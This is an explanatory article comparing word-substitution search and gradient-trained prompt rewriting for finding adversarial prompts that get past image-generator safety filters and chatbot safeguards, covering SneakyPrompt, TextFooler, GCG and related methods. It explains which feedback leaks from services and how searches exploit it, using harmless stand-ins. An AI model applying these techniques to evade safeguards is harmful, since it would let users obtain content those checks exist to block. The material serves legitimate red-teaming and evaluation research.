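# Gradient-based and word-substitution search for adversarial prompts against black-box models

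## Adversarial prompts, safety filters and what an outsider can observe

An adversarial prompt is a text input chosen to make a model produce output its safeguards should prevent, or make an error. Some people write such prompts to misuse a model, and safety researchers write them to find weaknesses before those people do. Much of the work on finding them automatically concerns text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Anyone can download and run some of these models, such as Stable Diffusion. Others, such as OpenAI's DALL·E 3, run on their owner's servers, and users send requests over the internet.

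A model is a black box to a tester who can only send prompts and observe the outputs. The tester cannot see its parameters (the numbers set during training) or the computations that lead to an answer. Each prompt and its response make up one query. One method for finding adversarial prompts in this setting, word-substitution search, takes a prompt that the service refuses and swaps words until a version gets through. Another trains a second model, called a prompt rewriter, to alter the prompt, and guides that training by estimating how the target model responds to small changes. Researchers who train rewriters claim that they have a large advantage over word-substitution search.

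Suppose an image service bans pictures of teddy bears. Peng, Ke and Liu (2024) used harmless substitutes of this kind in *UPAM* for ethical and legal reasons. They treated ten object classes from a public collection of captioned photographs as "harmful", including pizza, kites, wine glasses and teddy bears, and trained a prompt rewriter to get pictures of them past filters that blocked them. These substitutes preserve the mechanics of filtering, but developers also try to keep harmful material out of a model's training data, which they don't do for ordinary objects like pizza.

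### How a service handles a request

Suppose a user of the teddy-bear service types "a teddy bear on a park bench". The prompt filter checks the text before the service generates an image. The simplest filters look for words from a list. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image safety, has dictionaries ranging from 20 terms for weapons and conflict to 440 for company logos. A list containing "teddy bear" would block this request but not one for "a plush toy with round ears". Other filters score the whole text and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audits an open-source classifier that works this way, with a threshold of 0.5. Such a filter may well block the plush toy request too.

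If the text passes, a text encoder converts it into lists of numbers that guide the image generator, as *TokenProber* (2025) describes. The common type of generator, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Some developers put a safeguard inside this process. One such method, SLD, pushes the half-finished image away from harmful concepts, so the user still receives a picture, but a tamer one than the prompt described.

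The image checker runs last. Stable Diffusion's version uses CLIP, a public model that maps text and images to vectors in the same space so that a program can compare them. According to *SneakyPrompt* (2023), the checker computes the cosine between the new image's vector and stored vectors for 17 unsafe concepts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosine with any stored vector is too high, the checker withholds the image. The teddy-bear service needs only one stored vector.

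*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) puts the whole arrangement into one formula. Write $p$ for the prompt, $F$ for the generator, and $G_{pre}$ and $G_{post}$ for the two safeguards, each of which gives 1 for "let through":

$$S(p) = \begin{cases} F(p) & \text{if } G_{pre}(p) = 1 \text{ and } G_{post}(F(p)) = 1,\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The empty symbol stands for whatever the user receives when a request is denied. Early users of Stable Diffusion got a plain black picture, which Boykis (2022) traced to the safety filter. Commercial services more often send a written refusal.

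Both safeguards have changed considerably since then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that first checks the request against policy. A second model, trained to reason about the intent of a prompt, then inspects everything that goes into the generator and the picture that comes out. (OpenAI has since listed a card for version 2.6.) The formula still fits such a system, but the experiments on trained rewriters mostly used a word list as the prompt filter, which is much easier to get past than a model that reasons about intent.

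### Why text does not move in small steps

A text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where related meanings are usually close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the difficulty. If "teddy" is at (0.9, 0.1) and "cushion" is at (0.5, 0.7), the point halfway between them, (0.7, 0.4), is a valid position in the space but doesn't correspond to any word.

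The most powerful search methods in machine learning work by small adjustments. They need a loss, which is a single number measuring how far a result falls short of the goal, and a gradient, which is the vector of how the loss changes when each adjustable number changes slightly. For example, a system might have two dials and a current loss of 0.60. Turning only the first dial up by 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.58, and turning only the second up by 0.01 raises it to 0.61. Dividing each change in the loss by 0.01 gives a gradient of roughly (−2, 1). To reduce the loss, the search method turns the first dial up slightly and the second down slightly, then measures again.

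Following a gradient works well on images because pixel values can change in small steps. Raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 still gives a valid image, which hardly anyone could tell from the original. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can therefore follow the gradient through thousands of invisible changes. Prompts can't be changed this gradually, since there is no word a hundredth of the way from "teddy" to "cushion". The tester has to switch to another token, and the gradient at the original token may be a poor guide to the loss at the new one.

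The tester can get around this by choosing among whole words without a gradient on the text, as substitution methods do. Alternatively, the tester can use a prompt rewriter to generate the words and adjust the rewriter's own parameters, which are numbers and can change in small steps.

### What comes back to the tester

The American standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For an image service, it helps to divide them further by what the tester can observe.

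A tester with white-box access has the model's parameters and can work backwards through the model to compute the exact gradient of any differentiable loss, for every adjustable number at once. *DiSCO* (2026), a paper on defences, classifies two well-known attacks, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk, as white-box. UnlearnDiffAtk recovers concepts that developers had tried to erase from a model. Neither attack can be run directly on a closed service, although a tester can prepare prompts on an open model and try them elsewhere.

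Numerical scores reveal less, but still a lot. OpenAI's moderation interface, for instance, returns a separate violation score for each category of harm. If the teddy-bear service did the same, one denied prompt might score 0.91 and a variant 0.84. Both fail, but the tester now knows that the variant is closer to passing. A zeroth-order estimate approximates the gradient using only loss values at nearby points, by dividing differences like this one by the size of the change that produced them. Coarse scores spoil the estimate because they hide small differences. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.91 and 0.88 are both 0.9. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, customers of its Imagen model can ask for rounded scores, but only for content that the filters let through, so the scores are missing for the prompts that failed.

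Suppose the service returns pictures and no scores. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) assumes this setting and lets the tester bring in an outside model to judge the picture. With CLIP in that role, the tester takes the returned image $I$ and the original, forbidden prompt $p$ and computes

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \cos\big(E_{img}(I),\, E_{txt}(p)\big),$$

where $E_{img}$ and $E_{txt}$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. A picture whose cosine with "a teddy bear on a park bench" is 0.29 has a loss of 0.71 and beats one at 0.24. The number is a surrogate, something accessible that takes the place of something hidden. It measures whether the picture has the intended meaning and carries no direct information about how near the picture came to being withheld.

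Pass/deny feedback is the least informative kind, at one bit per query. A tester can use it to estimate how often a rewriter's prompts get through and, with enough queries, to find roughly where "deny" turns into "pass". But an ordinary gradient estimate doesn't work when every attempt fails. Peng and colleagues point out that one can define a loss for "no image came back", but its value stays the same until an attempt succeeds. If two slightly different rewriters are both refused, each has a loss of 1, so the difference is 0 and the estimate gives no direction.

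Real services fall between these levels. Google Cloud documents separate response fields for blocked prompts and blocked images in its Gemini image models, with codes that name the category of harm. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, a customer who gets fewer images than requested can infer that the filters removed some of the output. OpenAI's interface appears to reveal less. In a forum post titled *API Issue*, one developer reported requesting six images and receiving only a message that the safety system had rejected the request. Black-box services therefore differ widely in how much a tester learns from each query, and a method that needs returned images cannot work when the service returns none.

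### What counts as success

In *PLA* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an adversarial prompt must meet three conditions: it contains none of the filter's listed words, the resulting image passes the image checker, and the image keeps the meaning of the original prompt. Peng and colleagues require much the same. For the teddy-bear service, "a dog on a park bench" meets the first two conditions but fails the third. A prompt is therefore adversarial only relative to the original prompt that the service blocked.

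The last two conditions are in tension. The picture has to look like a teddy bear to whoever judges the test but not to the image checker, so an attack succeeds only when the two disagree. The results therefore depend heavily on who judges. Lyu and colleagues used six human evaluators for the online services and three automatic checkers for the models they ran themselves. The same three checkers also served as the safeguards that the images had to pass, which makes the scores for those models harder to interpret.

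OpenAI's September test, which ran prompts designed to elicit forbidden images through the complete system, shows how the conditions can fail separately. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe picture without the forbidden content, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. For sexual content, 10.4% produced a safe picture and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply to one fixed set of prompts.

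The usual summary of such tests is the attack success rate (ASR). ASR-N is the share of prompts for which at least one of N outputs counts as a success. N matters because the generator starts from fresh noise each time. For example, a tester might generate four pictures from each of five rewritten prompts. The first prompt gives a teddy bear that passes in all four pictures, the second and third in one picture each, and the other two in none. Six of the twenty pictures succeed, so a tester who draws a single picture per prompt can expect an ASR-1 of 30%. Three of the five prompts succeed at least once, so ASR-4 is 60%. On the same pictures, ASR-4 can't be lower than the expected ASR-1, since extra pictures only add chances to succeed.

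If every picture had the same independent chance $q$ of success, the relation would be

$$\text{ASR-}N = 1 - (1-q)^N,$$

and a chance of 30% would give an ASR-4 of 76%. The example falls short of that because its successes bunch on one prompt. Published figures show the same pattern. On SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, Lyu and colleagues report an ASR-1 of 76.20% and an ASR-4 of 95.37% for their best rewriter against the built-in checker, where the formula would predict 99.7%. For SneakyPrompt, a substitution method, on the older version 1.5 they report 24.80% and 44.82%, and the formula gives 68%. Evidently some prompts work nearly every time while others hardly ever do, and for SneakyPrompt the split looks much sharper.

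An attack success rate (ASR) is therefore close to meaningless without its N. On SDXL with the built-in checker, Lyu and colleagues report an ASR-4 of 72.98% and an ASR-1 of 41.37% for MMA-Diffusion. A reader who saw those figures in separate papers could think they described two methods of very different strength. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which attack works best rest on mismatched comparisons or poor measurements. Differences in the judge or the set of prompts can distort a comparison as much as a difference in N. Neither ASR-1 nor ASR-4 is the right measure in general, but ASR-4 is closer to what one request exposes on a service like Imagen, which returns four images per request by default.

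### The claim about search space

Substitution methods choose each replacement word from a set of allowed candidates, and these sets determine the search space, meaning all the prompts the method could produce. Lyu and colleagues, who presented PLA at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, write that most earlier methods search by word substitution and that the "limited search space" leads to "suboptimal performance compared to gradient-based training." Their main example is SneakyPrompt, which picks replacement words by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards successful choices. PLA instead trains a rewriter on an estimated gradient.

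The sentence makes a comparison and offers an explanation for it. Success rates can show whether the comparison is correct if N, the judge and the prompts match. But they can't confirm the explanation alone, because a substitution method would score just as badly if its search space contained many working prompts and the search ran out of queries before finding one.

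## Word-substitution search and the case for it

Researchers developed word-substitution search on text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, before they applied it to image generators. The usual test case is a classifier that gives the probability that a film review is negative or positive. The tester starts from a review that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a rewording that a person would still read the same way but the classifier gets wrong. Later methods followed the pattern of two early ones. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm to generate reworded texts. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, a simpler method that replaces words one at a time.

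### The steps of a substitution search

TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Write $X$ for the text, $X_{\setminus i}$ for the text without word $i$, and $P_Y$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $Y$. The importance of word $i$ is then

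$$s_i = P_Y(X) - P_Y(X_{\setminus i}).$$

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then removes words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

A tester with white-box access could rank the words by gradient and save the queries that a black-box ranking needs, but the ranking would hardly improve. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches, and in 12 of 15 comparisons the black-box rankings led to at least as many successful attacks as the gradient ranking.

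For each word, TextFooler then takes the nearest neighbours in an embedding space as candidate replacements. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences, so Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. A thesaurus avoids this problem but offers few synonyms for most words and none for many names. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses HowNet, a dictionary that describes words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if each has a sense described by the same units.

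Constraints then narrow the list of candidates. TextFooler keeps a word only if it has the same part of speech as the original and the sentence stays close enough in meaning, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. Alzantot and colleagues used a language model to discard words that don't fit their surroundings. These checks run on the tester's own computer and use no queries.

The constraints determine which results count as fair, and they make the search harder. TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Jin and colleagues had trained to classify film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5%. Without the sentence-meaning check, accuracy fell to 6.2% and the search used fewer queries, but the new texts differed more from the originals. Even with the checks on, TextFooler makes some errors, such as replacing "shows" in one sentence with "testify", which is a synonym only in legal contexts.

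TextFooler starts with the most important word and queries the classifier once for each candidate replacement. If any candidates change the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves to the next word. The search fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the label.

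### A worked example

An imaginary classifier labels a review negative when the probability of "negative" is above 0.5. The first query, with the review "A dull film with clumsy dialogue", returns 0.90. Deleting each of the six words in turn takes six more queries.

| Word deleted | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 |
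| with | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| clumsy | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| dialogue | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Suppose the search starts with "dull", whose candidates are "boring", "tedious", "slow", "blunt" and "dullness". The part-of-speech check removes "dullness", and the meaning check removes "blunt", which matches "dull" as applied to a knife but not to a film. Testing the other three takes one query each and gives scores of 0.93 for "boring", 0.84 for "tedious" and 0.66 for "slow". None of them changes the label, so the search keeps "slow", which has the lowest score, and moves to "clumsy". Three candidates for "clumsy" pass the checks, with scores of 0.72 for "inept", 0.55 for "awkward" and 0.44 for "ungainly". The score for "ungainly" is below 0.5, so the classifier now labels the review positive.

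The result is "A slow film with ungainly dialogue", which any reader would recognize as criticism. The search changed two of the six words and used 13 queries: one for the original, six for the ranking and six for the candidates.

### What each search tries next

The search in the example is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. It also ranks the words in advance and tries them in that order. Plain greedy search has no ranking, so in every round it tries every candidate at every position and keeps the single best change. If "film" and "dialogue" also had three candidates each, the first round would take 12 queries and the second nine, since "dull" would already have been changed. With the query for the original, the total would be 22. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of words for ranked search, and to the square of that number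 for plain greedy search.

Both kinds of greedy search can miss a pair of changes that work only together. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best versions after each round and extending all of them. If it kept two versions, the second round of the example would take up to 18 queries instead of nine.

Genetic algorithms keep a larger population of reworded texts. In the version by Alzantot and colleagues, the texts that come closest to fooling the classifier are the most likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, and the algorithm then makes one more substitution in it. "A slow film with clumsy dialogue" and "A dull film with ungainly dialogue" could produce the review that fools the classifier in a single step. When Alzantot and colleagues only repeated the substitution step on a single text, they fooled a film-review classifier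 52% of the time. The genetic algorithm, using the same candidate substitutions, fooled it 97% of the time.

Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, also keeps a population but doesn't combine parents to produce children. Its inventors designed it for continuous spaces, where each member moves a little towards both the best point it has visited and the best point any member has visited. Words don't allow small moves, so Zang and colleagues used probabilities instead. In each round, a text has some chance of copying words from its own best earlier version and from the best version in the whole population. A random substitution may follow, and it becomes less likely as more words differ from the original.

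Yoo and colleagues compared these methods using the same candidates and constraints for each. They had noticed that people who proposed a new search method often also changed the search space, which made it unclear which change had produced the improvement. The table gives their results for BERT on film reviews, with candidates from HowNet. The last column is the average number of queries per successful attack.

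| Search | What it tries next | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | all candidates for the next word in the ranking | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy, unranked | all candidates at every position | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam, eight versions kept | the same, for each version kept | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic | children of the best versions, with one more change | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | versions that copy words from the best so far | 82.4% | 2,039 |

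The search space is the same in every row, so the gap of almost 29 points between the first row and the last comes from the search alone. A tester who saw only the first row might well blame the candidate sets for failures that a more thorough search would have avoided. Unranked greedy search achieves most of the gain, coming within four points of the particle swarm with about a tenth of the queries. Ranked search does much better on longer texts. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, it succeeded 91.9% of the time with 364 queries, while the particle swarm succeeded 96.6% of the time with 62,346. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, which would cover many image prompts, and ranked search for anything much longer.

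The evidence on how much the ranking contributes is mixed. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, changing the same share of them, BERT's accuracy on film reviews under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. But Yoo and colleagues let a random-order search continue through the whole text, and on film reviews it succeeded 48.8% of the time, against 53.6% with the deletion ranking. On Yelp the difference was larger, 72.3% against 91.9%, and the random order also changed more of the text. The ranking probably helps mainly by reducing the number of changes needed. A search that changes unimportant words moves the text further from its original meaning, and in a long text it may reach the limit set by the constraints before it gets to the words that matter.

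### From classifiers to image generators

An image generator returns a picture and no probability, so a substitution search needs another way to tell which of two failed prompts came closer. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *RIATIG*, a method presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, replaced the probability with the similarity of two pictures. The tester chooses a target picture $I_t$ that shows what the original prompt $p$ describes, and looks for a new prompt $p'$ that solves

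$$\max_{p'}\ \cos\big(E_{img}(F(p')),\,E_{img}(I_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\cos\big(E_{txt}(p'),\,E_{txt}(p)\big)>\eta,$$

where $F$ is the generator, $E_{img}$ and $E_{txt}$ are CLIP's encoders and $\eta$ is the smallest permitted distance between the two texts. In the teddy-bear case, the picture has to look like a teddy bear while the prompt has to read as if it were about something else.

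TextFooler must keep the text close in meaning to the original, because if the edits really make a negative review positive, the classifier is right to label it positive. RIATIG instead has to move the text away from the original prompt, because a filter would recognise anything similar, and only the picture has to keep the meaning.

RIATIG runs a genetic algorithm in which prompts whose pictures most resemble the target are the most likely to become parents. In the black-box setting, it still measures a word's importance by removing it, generating a picture from the remaining text and checking how much the similarity to the target changes. It is then more likely to alter words whose removal has a large effect. Alterations include word replacements and small spelling changes, and a final stage tidies the text to look natural. Liu and colleagues tested six image generators and report much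 higher success rates than earlier attacks on such models.

Yoo's comparison gives some reason to doubt that a genetic algorithm was the best choice, since on classifiers beam search usually did as well or better with fewer queries. But those classifiers always gave the same probability for the same text. An image generator can produce different pictures from the same prompt, so one unlucky picture can make a greedy search discard a good prompt. A genetic algorithm may be less prone to this because it keeps a population of prompts.

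SneakyPrompt replaces only the words likely to trigger the filter. It draws the replacements from pieces of words in CLIP's vocabulary, so they don't have to be synonyms or even real words. This gives far more candidates than a thesaurus would, so simple searches need many queries. With 1,000 candidate pieces and two pieces to choose for one word, trying every combination would take a million queries, and choosing greedily would take 2,000. *SneakyPrompt* uses brute-force, greedy and beam search as baselines and proposes reinforcement learning as an alternative that needs fewer queries.

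An agent, in this case a small neural network, gives each possible replacement a probability and draws one. If the safeguards let the request through, the reward $r$ is the CLIP similarity between the returned picture and the original prompt. If they refuse it, the reward is negative, and the penalty grows as the search goes on. The agent then adjusts its parameters to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -r \ln \pi,$$

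where $\pi$ is the probability it gave to the replacement it drew. Suppose it gave one replacement a probability of 0.20 and the picture came back with a similarity of 0.29. The loss is $-0.29 \ln 0.20$, or about 0.47. Raising the probability to 0.25 would lower the loss to 0.40, so the agent becomes more likely to draw that replacement again. After a refusal the sign of $r$ flips and the same formula makes the replacement less likely.

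SneakyPrompt's agent learns using a gradient, since the tester can see the agent's own parameters. SneakyPrompt is still a substitution method because each output is the starting prompt with certain words exchanged for others from a candidate set, and because the agent learns which exchanges work for only that prompt, so the next one needs a new search. Peng and colleagues similarly call earlier attacks such as RIATIG "enumeration-based" because the search starts again for every prompt and leaves no trained model to reuse. The contrast between "word substitution" and "gradient-based training" is therefore a little misleading. A prompt rewriter differs from SneakyPrompt in that it can recast a whole sentence and apply what it has learned to new prompts, and neither difference depends on how the training signal was obtained.

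### The strengths of substitution

A tester needs only one refused prompt to start a substitution search. The tester doesn't have to collect training prompts or train a rewriter, and the word vectors and encoders the search uses are free to download. For someone who wants to know whether a particular request can get through a particular service, training a rewriter might take far more effort than the answer is worth.

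The search also makes few assumptions about the target. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) note in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, which sets out their own gradient-based attack, that a zeroth-order estimate is useful only if the loss changes smoothly. Substitution does not need a smooth loss, because it compares finished texts. If "slow" scores 0.66 and "tedious" 0.84, the search can prefer "slow" without knowing what lies between them. A safeguard that blocks one word and passes its near neighbour creates the kind of jump that would mislead a gradient estimate.

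Word-substitution search can still work when the target returns only pass or deny. A greedy search can't choose between candidates from a label alone, but *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) works backwards from a success. It replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, however much this damages the text. It then puts original words back one at a time, starting with those that restore the most meaning, for as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic algorithm then improves the result. The approach needs random changes to produce a success at the start, which may be harder with an image service, because random replacements could easily get "a teddy bear on a park bench" past the filter by removing every trace of the bear.

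Attacking a single text takes a modest number of queries. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 to attack BERT on film reviews of about 20 words, and roughly two to eight per word across all their classification datasets. Long texts still require many queries, with news articles averaging 885 words taking 4,403. For image prompts, the examples listed in the first version of *SneakyPrompt* took between one and 39 queries each, with prompts about cats and dogs at the low end. These are selected successes and therefore weak evidence about the average, but they show how few queries a search can need when the filter is weak. The total grows with every further prompt because each one needs its own search.

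Word substitution preserves most of the original wording. On longer film reviews, TextFooler reduced an older neural network's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing an average of 5.1% of the words. Human readers mostly agreed that the changes preserved the content. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, 92.3% of readers' answers about the reworded reviews matched the original sentiment. The same readers gave the pairs of original and reworded reviews an average similarity rating of 2.23, on a scale from 1 for "very similar" to 4 for "very different". Alzantot and colleagues considered this a small difference, though it is close to the middle of the scale. The readers evidently noticed the changes but still understood the reviews correctly, which is what the test requires.

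The advantage is smaller when changing a single word can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not, so the model's answer should change. Readers gave the original and altered sentences the same label 85% of the time on this task, compared with 92% for film reviews. Some of the recorded successes are therefore not model errors.

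The most useful property for a defender may be that the result is easy to read. The worked example shows that the imaginary classifier relied heavily on "dull" and didn't treat "ungainly" as a criticism. If a trained rewriter had recast the whole sentence, the developer would know that the classifier had failed, but not which of the many changes was responsible. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) similarly argues that attacks that add noise to a picture show that an image classifier can fail but give people little idea of why. It instead uses a genetic algorithm to search for prompts that generate pictures the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier kept getting pictures of dogs wrong whenever the prompt mentioned snow, a developer would know what to look into.

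Word substitution is more useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses than for generating training data to fix them, at least at the scale of two experiments. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's results to BERT's training data, BERT's accuracy on film reviews under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%, although the attack had to change more words. Alzantot and colleagues retrained a classifier with 1,000 reworded reviews. It got nearly all of the added reviews right but did no better against new attacks, so it had learned those particular rewordings and little about rewording in general.

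Researchers still choose word-substitution search when small, countable changes matter. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) tests text classifiers with a genetic search over synonyms that also tries to replace few words. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses substitution to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It first creates versions of a question, each with one keyword deleted or replaced by a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly combines and alters these versions. In each round, it is more likely to select versions closer to the original question, which limits drift in meaning.

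## Gradient-trained prompt rewriting and the case for it

A substitution search on a black-box model needs one query for every candidate it tests. A tester with white-box access can avoid most of these queries, because one backward pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible swap. Researchers developed prompt rewriters to recover some of this advantage when the target returns only its outputs.

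### Predicting a million swaps

The basic rule comes from *HotFlip* by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), an attack on classifiers that read text letter by letter. It works the same way for whole tokens. Suppose token $a$ stands at some position in a prompt and the tester wants to know what would happen to the loss $L$ if token $b$ replaced it. Write $e_a$ and $e_b$ for the two embeddings and $g$ for the gradient of the loss at that position. Close to $e_a$ the loss behaves almost like a straight line, so

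$$L(e_b) - L(e_a) \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot g.$$

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. As before, "teddy" is at (0.9, 0.1) and "cushion" is at (0.5, 0.7). Replacing "teddy" with "cushion" changes the coordinates by (−0.4, 0.6). If the gradient at "teddy" is (0.5, −0.2), the predicted change in the loss is (−0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × −0.2), or −0.32. For "plush" at (0.8, 0.3), the same calculation gives −0.09. A tester who wants a low loss would therefore try "cushion" first.

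Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the rule with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient also has one entry per token, and the prediction is the entry for $b$ minus the entry for $a$. This gives the same number as the version with embeddings. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) uses the embedding version to search for short phrases that make a classifier fail on whatever text they accompany.

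A 20-token prompt and a 50,000-token vocabulary allow about a million single-token swaps, and testing them all would take about a million forward passes. The gradient rule needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients at all 20 positions. Ranking the swaps then takes only multiplication and addition.

The ranking can be wrong because the straight line is a good approximation only for short moves. "Cushion" is about three times as far from "teddy" as "plush" is, so its estimate of −0.32 is less reliable. The rule also scores each swap separately, so Ebrahimi and colleagues combined it with a beam search that recomputes the gradients after every change.

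The gradient-based search fooled a letter-based news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong label. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" moved a story about Soweto's centenary from "World" to "Sci/Tech". Swapping whole words was much harder, since exact gradients help little when constraints leave few words to choose from. Under strict limits on meaning and grammar, one or two swaps per text produced only 41 successes on film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

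### Checking the predictions

One remedy is to use the gradient only to shortlist changes, then measure the real loss for each. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) tried this on a classifier for abusive comments. Their version changed an average of 3.2 letters per comment, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a wide beam search, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), became the standard form of this approach for chatbots. It adds a string of tokens to a request and defines a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens for every position in the string. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlisted swaps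 and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss.

AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in picking one position before looking for a replacement. This seemingly minor difference had a large effect. In a test that required an open chatbot to reproduce a given text exactly, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%, although both ran the model equally often at each step.

GCG is a substitution search because it replaces one token at a time. It can draw replacements from the whole vocabulary, and it uses the gradient to choose which ones to test. This is consistent with Yoo and colleagues' finding that gradients hardly improve the choice of which word to change. Choosing the replacement is harder, since there are 50,000 possible tokens at each position.

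### Blending tokens

The alternative is to make the text itself continuous for as long as the search lasts. Instead of one token at each position, the tester keeps a table of scores with a row for each position and a column for each token. A function called softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A position that is 70% "teddy" and 30% "cushion" has the embedding

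$$0.7\,(0.9, 0.1) + 0.3\,(0.5, 0.7) = (0.78, 0.28).$$

No word has this embedding, but a tester with white-box access can still feed it to the model. Small changes in the scores now produce small changes in the input, so ordinary gradient descent works.

The result must eventually become words again. A plain average could settle on a blend that works well although none of its tokens does. The Gumbel-softmax method discourages this by adding random noise to the scores and dividing them by a number called the temperature, $T$. If $\theta_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\gamma_j$ its noise, the token's weight is

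$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + \gamma_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\theta_v + \gamma_v)/T\big)}.$$

According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), the weights become more even as the temperature rises. As the temperature approaches zero, one token has nearly all the weight, and each token is as likely to be that one as if the tester had drawn directly from the probabilities. The search therefore uses inputs that resemble real text during training.

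In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) applied the method to text classifiers. They added penalties for clumsy language and for drifting from the original meaning, and optimised everything together. A low loss on blends of tokens doesn't guarantee success with real tokens, so they drew complete texts from the finished table until one fooled the classifier. BERT's accuracy on news articles fell to 2.5%. A leading word-replacement attack had left it at 10.6%, but that attack had no access to gradients, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of that access.

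In the chatbot test by Zou and colleagues, the same Gumbel-softmax attack produced no exact matches. The method that succeeded was GCG, which combines a gradient with a search over real tokens. So even with perfect gradients, relying on them alone isn't always better than substitution.

### Moving the gradient to the rewriter

Neither approach works directly on a black-box service. The service accepts only text, so a tester can't send it a position that is 70% "teddy", and it doesn't provide the gradient GCG needs to make its shortlist. Zou and colleagues prepared prompts on open models and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggest that the prompts transferred well to the GPT models because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, a relationship that a tester can't count on with other services.

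A prompt rewriter keeps the continuous part on the tester's side. Let $R_\psi$ be a rewriter with parameters $\psi$, and let $S$ be the complete service, including its safeguards. For training prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the tester looks for parameters that minimise

$$J(\psi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(S(R_\psi(p_k)),\, p_k\big).$$

The service still receives ordinary text, and a zeroth-order estimate shows roughly which way to change $\psi$.

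This only moves the problem of discrete text. Suppose a rewriter always writes the word with the highest score, and "cushion" scores 2.00 and "plush" 1.90. Raising the score for "plush" by 0.05 leaves the prompt unchanged, but raising it by 0.15 changes the word, and the loss may jump. Averaging over many training prompts evens out some of these jumps, since different prompts change at different points. Whether it evens out enough of them has to be tested experimentally.

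### Three designs

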